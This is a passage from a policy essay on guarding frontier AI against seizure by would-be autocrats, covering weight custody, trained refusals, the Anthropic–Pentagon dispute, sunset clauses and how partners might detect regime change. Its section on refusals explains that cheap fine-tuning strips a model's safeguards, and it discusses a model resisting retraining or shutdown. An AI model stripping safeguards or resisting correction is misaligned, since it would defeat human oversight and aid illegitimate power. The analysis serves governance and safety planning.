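Forethought would avoid a single national project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and would make any such project coup-proof. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is wise. She notes that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to monopolise the computing power that frontier training needs, which could amount to a ban on rivals, though the law's reach is disputed.

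A ban on rivals would remove one of the best domestic checks, because nobody outside the project could offer the opposition a comparable model or judge the project's claims. The board and auditors would have to make up for that loss. Forethought's proposals would partly do so by giving outsiders access and limiting what any leader may use the AI for. A coup-proof project would probably need both sets of safeguards, and Congress would have to set them up before the project had anything worth seizing.

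### Refusals trained into the model

Developers already tell their models not to help with a takeover. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave and which it uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude must never help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks.

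OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the version current at the start of 2026, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. This commits the company itself as well as guiding its models.

A gradual takeover would be hard for a model to recognise. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. But a user may show the model only one small task. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. A model that helped draft such a law might have mistaken it for an ordinary pension reform.

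The bigger weakness is that further training can remove a model's trained refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Llama 2-Chat, an open model with 70 billion weights, until it almost never refused harmful requests in two standard tests. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. Retraining a frontier model would cost more because it is much larger, but a government that has captured a national data centre can afford it.

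Developers can make some abilities harder to restore by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute did this for biological weapons, and their models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. Leaving material out won't work for coups, because a model needs to know about law, strategy and persuasion for its ordinary work.

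Anthropic also tells Claude not to resist retraining, even if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or that Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct. In those cases Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive people, commit sabotage or resist being shut down. This is a sensible precaution while nobody can verify that a model's values are good, since a model that resists correction could be very dangerous. It also means that if new rulers seize the weights, Claude might refuse to help them at first, but they might be able to retrain it to obey within days.

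Trained refusals therefore depend on custody of the weights. Key holders could release the model's key only to software that answers queries and can't change or export the weights. As long as the hardware resisted tampering, the new rulers would have to use the model as its developers left it, including its refusals. Once they had a readable copy of the weights, the refusals would delay them only until they had retrained the model. They could do this on machines that send no reports to anyone, so people abroad might not find out.

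### Anthropic's contract against the Defense Department

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how contract terms hold up against a government that wants to remove them. Forethought's confidence in terms of service applies to *technically enforced* ones, and the terms in this case were weaker. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that covered military use of Claude was purely contractual. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or their scores, and the scoring couldn't block anything.

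The department could therefore have tried to break the contract and use Claude for mass surveillance without Anthropic seeing it. Instead, in autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to change the terms to allow "all lawful uses". The policy already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

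Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He said the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that a company should have no say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

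On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would blacklist the company, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and some cut off access within hours. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any business with the company. Meanwhile OpenAI, a rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

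Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, Judge Rita Lin's temporary injunction took effect on 2 April, 34 days after Trump's order. Her final ruling in August found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

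The appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

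The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in Lin's case requires an "adversary" who might commit sabotage or subversion, while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat reports, but found its motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

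On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

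The contract gave Anthropic some protection. Nobody is known to have forced it to hand over an unrestricted model, and the public learned of the dispute while it was going on. But the courts were slow. The department had given its staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude, so the deadline fell around 1 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

All this happened under a government that still argued its case in court. New rulers who ignore courts could keep using the copies of the model they already had. If the appeals ruling stands, even rulers who obey the law could exclude a supplier because its model refuses certain tasks, which gives companies that want military contracts a reason to train their models to refuse less.

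The dispute also shows that two of Forethought's safeguards conflict. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one has built a secret loyalty into its AI, but it also makes it easier for the government to get around any one supplier's refusal. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Congress could remove this way around a refusal by requiring the same limits in every military AI contract, though a later majority could repeal that requirement.

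### The case against many vetoes

Every additional veto adds delay, during which an enemy or hackers shutting down a power grid could continue their attack. Suppose officials need four approvals to use a model in a crisis and can reach each approver within an hour 90% of the time. They would reach all four in time only about 66% of the time. If each approver also wrongly refused 5% of requests, the officials would get permission within the hour only about 53% of the time.

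One reply is to let officials act first and justify themselves later. American law lets the attorney general start emergency intelligence surveillance without a court order, provided he applies for one within seven days. The same approach could work for running an existing model, because the approvers could stop its use a few days later. It would be a mistake for retraining or releasing a model, since nobody could reliably recover the retrained or released copy afterwards. Few emergencies would require retraining or release within hours, and a leader planning a coup would probably claim that one did.

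Vetoes can also provoke the takeover they are meant to prevent. The political scientist Juan Linz argued in 1990 that presidential systems are fragile partly because a president and a legislature can both claim to speak for the voters, with no democratic way to settle a deadlock. Armies have sometimes intervened in such deadlocks. A leader who can't get a model released during a real crisis may find public support for setting the vetoes aside. That is a good reason to have few vetoes and reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse.

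The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and nobody elected Amodei, its chief executive. If a company can decide which lawful operations a military may carry out, voters can't remove the person responsible. When many bodies hold vetoes, each can also blame another for a delay.

A supplier that declines to sell for some purposes doesn't necessarily have a veto, since the government can buy elsewhere. That gets harder as one company pulls ahead. If only one company had a model good enough to defend the country's networks, its refusal would be a veto. The case for giving that decision to a legislature or court would then be much stronger, because those bodies answer to voters or to the law. But a leader dismantling checks on his power tries to capture legislatures and courts first, so some designers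 would still want a company, or a key holder abroad, to be able to refuse.

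## Expiry dates and renewal votes

A veto restrains new rulers only while someone is free to use it. Under a *sunset clause*, a power or agreement lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. This puts the burden on the rulers, who lose the access that came with office unless other people agree to extend it. Such a clause is especially useful against a leader who removes checks gradually, because his foreign partners can decline to renew without having to prove that he has become a dictator or agree on when it happened.

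How much this helps depends on what happens if the renewal fails.

### Three possible defaults

Suppose nine countries sign a custody treaty that runs from the start of 2030 to the end of 2039. The host country has half the chips. Renewing the treaty takes six votes, so four refusals are enough to let it expire. In 2038 the host's president cancels elections and jails his opponents. He wants to control the model without the other eight countries.

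| Default if renewal fails | What the host has on 1 January 2040 | What the partners have |
|---|---|---|
| The system locks | Chips that won't run the model, and an encrypted file | No working model either |
| The restrictions lapse | A running model that needs no foreign signatures | The same freedom, on the other half of the chips |
| Control returns to the host | The model, its keys and a legal claim to both | A duty to hand over their key shares |

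The default changes the president's incentives, even though the votes are the same in all three cases. If the system locks by default, he has to win five other governments' support to keep the model. Under either of the other defaults, he needs only three governments to join him in refusing, and he might get them by threats or bribes. He could then take the model without breaking any rule.

When arms control treaties expire, their restrictions usually lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, which ended the legal limits and left both countries with their weapons. Under the Suez Canal Company's concession, the canal itself was due to pass to Egypt in 1968, whoever ruled there. A state hosting frontier AI would probably ask for the same terms as Egypt's if it had a strong bargaining position, and those terms look harmless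 while everyone trusts its government.

Of the three, only a lock works against a hostile host, but it can also cut off the partners. A single vote on the whole treaty would force them to choose between letting the president keep access to the model and losing it themselves. The treaty could avoid this by requiring a separate vote on each member's access, so the other eight could keep using the model without the host.

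### How often powers actually expire

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, one of them from the banking crisis of 1933. The Act ended all four and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year, as Becky Little recounts for the History Channel.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* gives the status of each emergency in June 2026. The first 65 on its list date from November 1979 to May 2020:

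- Presidents were still renewing 30 of them (46%).
- Presidents had revoked 29 (45%), in several cases because a newer declaration replaced the old one.
- Four (6%) had expired or had no recorded renewal.
- Congress had ended one, the COVID-19 emergency.
- One, concerning the southern border, ended in 2021 and returned in 2025.

Even the 6% overstates how much power lapsed. One of the four emergencies, which protected Russian property connected with a uranium deal, expired in 2013, but the president had declared a new emergency protecting the same property a year earlier. An emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and presidents have kept renewing it since. The emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 received its 25th consecutive renewal in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for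 25th Year in a Row*).

Renewal became routine largely because the president who uses the powers also renews them. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency early, but the president can veto it. The 1976 Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that procedure unusable. According to Liberty Nation, an opinion site citing a congressional report, Congress has made 16 attempts to end emergencies by resolution, only one of which became law. A custody treaty that let the host renew its own access each year would have the same weakness.

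Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test, because Congress itself has to vote. It lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and extended it at each of the first seven deadlines, for periods ranging from weeks to years. The last two extensions came within a fortnight in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that the second moved the deadline to 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that Congress missed that deadline and Section 702 lapsed for the first time.

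The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law had a transition clause, which keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. A court had approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies could carry on until March 2027. After that they would generally need a separate court order for each target. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

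A company that refused to cooperate would probably lose in court. The Brennan Center notes that Yahoo refused in 2008, during a gap between Section 702 and its predecessor, and the court ordered it to comply. Days before the 2026 lapse, two senior senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

A custody treaty could fail in the same way. If the president in the example obtained a one-year operating licence on 30 December 2039, his chips would keep running the model for almost a year after the treaty expired. To prevent this, the treaty would have to make every licence end no later than the treaty does, and the chips would have to enforce that limit. A president can replace a lapsed law with an executive order, but he would still need the foreign signature.

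The people voting on a renewal may also lack the evidence they need. The court that approved the surveillance in March reportedly found fault with the way analysts searched Americans' messages. By law, the administration had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had published neither by 27 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Two senators suspected that officials wanted to secure a renewal first. Custody partners could guard against this by agreeing that a member's access ends if its audit evidence is missing on the day of the vote.

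Supporters of Section 702 have also tried to attach its renewal to bills that Congress can hardly reject. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected in November, in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They argued that nobody in Congress knows who the next presidents will be and that constitutional protections "should not depend on who is president". *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

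Other counterterrorism laws have a similar record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. Canada's parliament voted 159 to 124 in 2007 to let powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning lapse, but it restored both in 2013. In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), the legal scholars Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams stress that an expiry date is a weak safeguard unless a serious review comes before the vote.

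Some of these powers may have been worth renewing, but legislators also know that voters may blame them if they let a power lapse and an attack follows. Governments would face similar pressure to renew a custody treaty if their hospitals and ministries depended on the model. They would be less likely to renew out of habit if they had a substitute ready.

### Rising supermajorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to keep emergencies from becoming routine. A president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. A fairly small minority could therefore end a long emergency by voting against renewal.

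Hungary offers an example of when a rule like Ackerman's, which raises the required majority in steps, might block a government. On 30 March 2020, its parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no fixed end date. That was 69% of all 199 members, enough for the 60% step but not the 70% step. But it was 72% of votes cast, which would fail only at the 80% step, so the rule would have to specify which total counts. A leader with a large majority could also try to repeal the rule before it blocked him, though he couldn't do so alone if it were part of a treaty.

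The table applies Ackerman's steps to nine treaty members, with the same invented 10% risks as in the key-sharing example.

| Extension | Share required | Votes needed out of nine | Chance that hostile members can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simple majority | 5 | 0.09% |
| Next | 60% | 6 | 0.8% |
| Next | 70% | 7 | 5.3% |
| All later ones | 80% | 8 | 23% |

A designer therefore has to choose carefully what the rising threshold applies to. Applying it to ordinary use of the model would eventually cut off legitimate members too, and applying it to the limits on the host would make those limits harder to renew at each vote.

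Expiry dates and renewal votes suit exceptional powers better than custody itself. The treaty might let the host run the model without foreign signatures for two weeks during a war. Each extension would need more votes than the last, until the host needed seven other governments to agree. A war could continue after those governments stopped agreeing to extensions, but the host would then return to the normal rules rather than lose the model.

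### Treaties that are meant to be temporary

Governments that can't agree on permanent terms sometimes sign an interim treaty and promise to renegotiate it, as Intelsat's founders did in 1964. They aimed to have definitive arrangements in force by the start of 1970, but the talks took three years longer. The interim terms stayed in force throughout, so the satellites kept working.

Keeping the interim terms in force until members agree on new ones favours whichever member likes those terms best, because that member can stall. The United States nevertheless accepted a smaller share of the votes in 1973. A new regime that inherited a majority in an AI project might be much less willing to give it up.

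The draft treaty in Forethought's nine-country proposal, by the philosopher William MacAskill, is also an interim arrangement. Members would replace it with a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have two years at most, and if it hadn't arrived by 2045, they would have to settle permanent terms without knowing what it was like. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI existed, but the draft doesn't specify who appoints its members. A government that wanted to delay the talks would have a reason to fill the committee with allies.

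One of Forethought's stated aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and an interim term leaves room to correct mistakes. But it also delays the hardest bargaining until the host may have had AGI on its territory for up to five years, when the partners' money and chip-making equipment might matter much less.

The draft also has no default arrangement if the talks fail. If the project copied Intelsat, the interim terms would continue, and the United States could keep its 52% of the equity by rejecting every alternative. If the treaty simply ended, members would no longer need permission for large training runs, and half the chips would still be on American soil. A lock would give the partners more leverage but make Washington less likely to sign.

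Members can also vote to make a temporary treaty permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, after countries without nuclear weapons obtained new commitments on disarmament and the Middle East. The treaty became more stable, but those countries gave up the chance to demand further commitments in return for renewing it.

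### Deadlines as a chance to defect or extort

When a custody arrangement has an expiry date, every member knows when refusing to renew it will give them the most leverage. In June 2026 the US House rejected a short extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198, after Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte was acting director of national intelligence. President Trump later said he would oppose a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Democrats and Trump both used the deadline to press for something else. Custody partners may want this leverage to restrain a dangerous host, but the host can use it as well.

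How much the host can extract by threatening to refuse renewal depends largely on what happens if renewal fails. Suppose continued shared access is worth 10 to the host. If a failed renewal gave it sole control, worth 12, the partners would have to offer concessions worth at least 2 to make it stay. If a failed renewal locked the model and left the host with alternatives worth 3, the host would lose 7 by refusing. Its threat to refuse would be less credible, though a ruler who thought the partners would lose even more might still try it. Letting the other eight renew without the host would reduce their losses and weaken the threat further.

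Staggered terms reduce the risk that many members leave together. If all nine terms end on the same day, one crisis could give every government a lawful way out at once. If each member instead has a nine-year term and one term ends each year, a three-year crisis could release at most three members, leaving the six needed to unlock the model. A four-year crisis could release four, leaving only five.

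Staggering the expiry dates protects much less against the departure of a host with half the chips, because losing it matters more than losing any other member. The host could have a one-year term while its partners had longer ones. New rulers in the host state would then need fresh consent within a year of taking power, and they couldn't use their partners' renewals to make demands every year. A host would probably accept such unequal terms only in exchange for something valuable, such as a larger share of the computing.

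Neither safeguard stops a host that expects to lose the vote from trying to steal the weights beforehand. An early vote gives the partners time to move services elsewhere and the host's engineers time to attack the machines. If the vote goes against the host, the partners could switch it to daily licences at once and allow a longer wind-down only for services running outside its territory.

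## Deciding that a member's regime has changed

Renewal votes happen on known dates, but a member's regime could change a week after one. The other members then have to agree that it has changed before they can suspend that member. This is probably the hardest step in the arrangement, because they can use keys, licences and votes to shut out new rulers only if enough of them recognise that the regime has changed.

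Coups are usually visible within hours, because soldiers occupy the capital and somebody announces a new government. But the coup's leaders may deny that it is one. When Zimbabwe's army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home in November 2017, a general said on television that it was not a military takeover. Mugabe resigned within a week, a Zimbabwean judge ruled the army's actions lawful, and the African Union never suspended the country.

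Executive aggrandizement gives the partners much less clear evidence that the regime has changed. Suppose a president replaces the electoral commission in his first year, forces older judges to retire in his second and hands the main broadcaster to a friend in his third. Parliament approves each step. His ambassadors can truthfully say that everything was legal and that some of the partners have similar laws. Partners who object in the first year seem to be overreacting, but if they wait until the third, he has had plenty of time to put loyal engineers in the data centre.

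Under a six-of-nine threshold, four partners can keep the model locked without a formal decision, but they need one to carry on without the suspect member, remove its votes or replace its key share. They therefore need a rule for what triggers that decision.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Likely false alarm | Likely miss | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the other members | Rivals use a disputed election to settle another quarrel | Allies protect the accused government | Governments that trade votes; the accused, through threats or bribes |
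| Court ruling | A court treats an unpopular but lawful reform as a breach | A packed domestic court approves everything; a foreign one takes years | Whoever appoints the judges |
| Expert panel | Experts mistake policies they dislike for a change of regime | Experts wait for certainty | Whoever chooses, pays or briefs them |
| Published democracy ratings | A small drop or a new method pushes a score below the line | Ratings lag behind events | The raters' funders; governments that hide information |
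| Observable acts, such as a cancelled election | A government postpones an election in a real emergency | A leader holds unfair elections on time | A leader who studies the list and avoids everything on it |

Even observable acts, which look like the most objective trigger, need interpretation. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of suspected foreign interference, and voters didn't choose a president until the following May. New Zealand postponed its 2020 general election by four weeks because of the pandemic. A treaty that automatically suspended any member for cancelling or delaying an election would have suspended both countries, but not Hungary, where Viktor Orbán held national elections on schedule throughout his 16 years in power.

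Ratings are better at detecting slow decline, but they are slow to do so. Freedom House, an American research group, downgraded Hungary to "partly free" in February 2019, almost nine years after Orbán returned to office. It long relied on the American government for most of its income, so it would be an awkward judge of a change of regime in Washington.

Courts may contradict each other. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland a million euros a day for ignoring an order about a body that disciplined judges. The same month, Poland's constitutional tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. If a custody treaty hadn't specified which court's rulings applied, each side would have had a ruling to rely on.

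An expert panel can weigh a pattern of small legal steps that no list would catch. The member states could choose retired judges and scholars from countries outside the project, give them fixed terms and require them to publish an opinion within two weeks of a request. The accused government would still call them biased, and in a close case it might be right.

Partners might do better to watch for acts that affect custody itself, such as expelling their inspectors, stopping attestation reports or dismissing the officials who hold signing keys. They can check for these without judging the state of another country's democracy. However, partners relying on these signs alone would miss a leader who dismantles the courts but leaves the data centre alone until he is ready to take it.

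Whatever the trigger, false alarms are likely to outnumber real ones because gradual changes of regime are rare. As an invented example, suppose each of nine members has a 1% chance of such a change every year, and the trigger is an expert panel that catches 80% of changes but wrongly accuses 3% of sound governments each year. The panel would raise an alarm about once every three years, and only 21% of its alarms would be right. If the treaty also required a second, independent trigger with the same accuracy, 88% of alarms would be right, but the pair would miss 36% of real changes instead of 20%. In practice, two triggers would rely on much of the same news, so the second would help less than this.

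How much evidence the partners need should therefore depend on what they plan to do. One doubtful alarm could justify pausing new permissions for a few days, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a country's data centres.

### Poland and Hungary under Article 7

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the union to suspend a member's voting rights. Four-fifths of the other governments can first declare a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Every government except the accused has to agree before the union can find that a serious and persistent breach already exists. A weighted majority can then suspend that member's voting rights.

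EU institutions have started the procedure only twice, according to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026). The European Commission started it against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Neither case reached the sanctions stage. Sanctions require unanimity, so a single veto can block them, and Hungary and Poland each promised to veto sanctions against the other.

Elections eventually brought the change that the procedure hadn't. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition had replaced the previous government. Orbán lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti* reports that Magyar's government had changed more than a hundred laws by November. Arguably, neither country's regime had fully changed, since voters could still remove the government.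 Nobody could have been sure of that in 2020, which is a good reason to make any suspension based on such evidence reversible.

Ending the procedure has also been difficult. Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported in September that Parliament was preparing to close the Hungarian case. Closing it takes a two-thirds majority, or 480 of 719 members if all vote. The European People's Party (EPP), which has 184 seats and includes Magyar's party, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breaches EU values. Right-wing groups with almost 200 seats never supported the case. The EPP and these groups together are about a hundred votes short, and in late November the socialists, liberals and greens still thought it was too early to close the case. Parliament was due to vote in December.

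Party loyalty can distort these judgements in both directions. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist in the Parliament, accused the EPP of looking away for more than a decade while Orbán's party was a member. The EPP is now pressing for leniency towards another member party, but in this case it can cite a hundred new laws as evidence of change.

The EU acted much faster on a narrower question, whether breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. A separate rule lets a weighted majority of governments withhold money if they do. The Commission opened a case against Hungary in April 2022, and by December the governments had suspended 6.3 billion euros. Gândul's *Peter Magyar anunță un acord cu Metsola pentru închiderea procedurii Articolului 7* puts the suspended funds that Magyar wanted to unlock at more than 16 billion euros, which includes money held back under other rules. Dobrev, one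 of Orbán's opponents, attributes his defeat to the loss of this money, but governments lose elections for many reasons.

Custody partners could copy this approach. They might agree within a week that a member's audit evidence was missing, even if they disagreed for years about whether that member was still a democracy.

Unanimity would be a bad rule for them. Suppose eight members judge the ninth, and each of the eight has the same invented 10% risk of being hostile as in the key-sharing example. There is a 57% chance that at least one is hostile and can block the suspension. If six of the eight votes were enough, blocking it would take at least three hostile members, and the chance of that is 3.8%. Six hostile members could also suspend an innocent government, but the chance of that is about 0.002%. As before, a common shock would make both of these chances much higher.

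### African Union suspensions after coups

The African Union does not let governments that take power unconstitutionally participate in its activities. A 15-member council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, so one government friendly to the new regime can't block a suspension. ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, has a similar rule.

| Case | Votes needed | Time to a decision |
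|---|---|---|
| Poland, Article 7, 2017 | All other governments, to find a breach | None in over six years; closed in 2024 |
| Hungary, Article 7, 2018 | All other governments, to find a breach | None in over eight years |
| Hungary, EU funds, 2022 | Weighted majority of governments | Under eight months |
| Sudan, African Union, 2021 | Two-thirds of the council | Two days |
| Niger, African Union, 2023 | Two-thirds of the council | 27 days until the announcement |
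| Gabon, African Union, 2023 | Two-thirds of the council | One day |

The voting rule explains only part of the difference, because a coup is also easier to recognise than a slow takeover. African governments have done less about slow takeovers. The AU's democracy charter also covers constitutional changes that prevent voters from replacing their government, but the AU isn't known to have suspended any member on that ground. Tunisia kept its seat after its president suspended parliament in July 2021 and began ruling by decree.

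Even coups can be ambiguous. Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló on 26 November 2025 and stopped the release of election results. *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau after coup* (Ulebor, 2025) reports that ECOWAS suspended the country the next day. But the opposition candidate, Fernando Dias da Costa, claimed that he had won the election and that Embaló had organised the coup himself, which Embaló denied.

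ECOWAS didn't have to settle that dispute before acting. It demanded both Embaló's release and the publication of the results, so the suspension made sense whichever man was telling the truth. An AI partnership could likewise disable a member's key share without deciding who rightfully owned it. Giving the share straight back to a deposed president might reward someone who had staged his own coup.

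Quick suspensions haven't restored many elected governments. Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, has been in detention since the coup of July 2023. Within days of that coup, ECOWAS threatened to use force, but the junta stayed, and Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso later left ECOWAS. The AU still excludes the three military governments, but it talks to them and wants to help them fight jihadists. It also opposes every seizure of power by force, even against rulers who took power that way themselves. AFP's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the head of the AU's commission condemned a failed mutiny against Niger's junta.

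Time and lobbying also weaken suspensions. PressAfrik's *Fin du sommet de l’Union africaine* reports that at its February 2026 summit, the AU declared "no tolerance" for unconstitutional changes of power. The generals who had seized power in Guinea and Gabon, and had since won elections, attended. PressAfrik's *Union africaine* reports that the same month, Egypt was chairing the council that handles suspensions and lobbied it to readmit Sudan. Egypt had itself been suspended after its 2013 coup and returned within a year, once the general behind the coup had become president. Other countries insisted that Sudan hold elections first, and the council's final statement didn't mention readmission.

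### Venezuela's gold in London

Suspending a member leaves open who, if anyone, should inherit its share. Governments have faced this problem with money and gold that a country kept abroad before its rulers changed or lost recognition.

Venezuela deposited 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England in 2008. Many governments rejected Nicolás Maduro's 2018 re-election, and in February 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. Each man then appointed a board to run the central bank, and both boards claimed the gold.

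The test was whom the British government recognised. Britain's Supreme Court held in December 2021 that judges had to accept the government's choice of Guaidó, even though Maduro controlled the country and its central bank. It left other legal issues to lower courts, which sided with Guaidó's board. In January 2023, before the case was over, the opposition abolished Guaidó's interim government, and the gold stayed in the vault.

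American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. After two earthquakes in June, she asked for Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England to help pay for rebuilding. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, had said after Maduro's capture that Britain still didn't recognise the Venezuelan government and that the Bank had to decide independently (Padinger, 2026, *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold*).

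By September, Rodríguez's government and the opposition were close to a deal. finanzen.at's *Venezuela’s $4B gold stash closer to leaving London* (2026) reports that the gold would move to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York under supervision. Caracas would have legal control and might use the gold as collateral, but couldn't sell it immediately. The Bank of England said it couldn't follow instructions until a British court had ruled on who controlled the account. The Foreign Office also left the matter to the courts, though the Supreme Court had followed the government's position on recognition.

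No transfer had been reported by late October, when Caracas told its foreign ministry and attorney general to press the claim, according to *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold* (Martinez, 2026). More than seven years after Britain recognised Guaidó, nobody had a usable claim to the gold. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) puts the gold's value at about $4 billion, roughly twice the court's figure from 2022, but an AI model locked away for seven years would probably be worth very little by the end.

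### Afghanistan's reserves in Geneva

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, American institutions held about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR, 2024) reports that President Biden signed an order blocking the money on 11 February 2022, 180 days after the takeover. The same day, the Treasury licensed the transfer of half of it for the benefit of the Afghan people.

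An account whose owner had no recognised government still needed someone to sign for it. American law, as published on GovInfo, lets the Secretary of State certify who may control a foreign state's property at a Federal Reserve bank, and it protects a bank that follows that person's instructions. The State Department had used this power for Guaidó in 2019. For Afghanistan, it certified two economists, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former central bank governor, and Shah Mehrabi, who still sat on the central bank's governing council.

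The State Department said it had considered their expertise, honesty and independence from the Taliban. Its special representative admitted that the choice "was not an open and democratic process". SIGAR found that a previous employer had dismissed one of the two for allegedly misrepresenting his credentials, which the department hadn't known.

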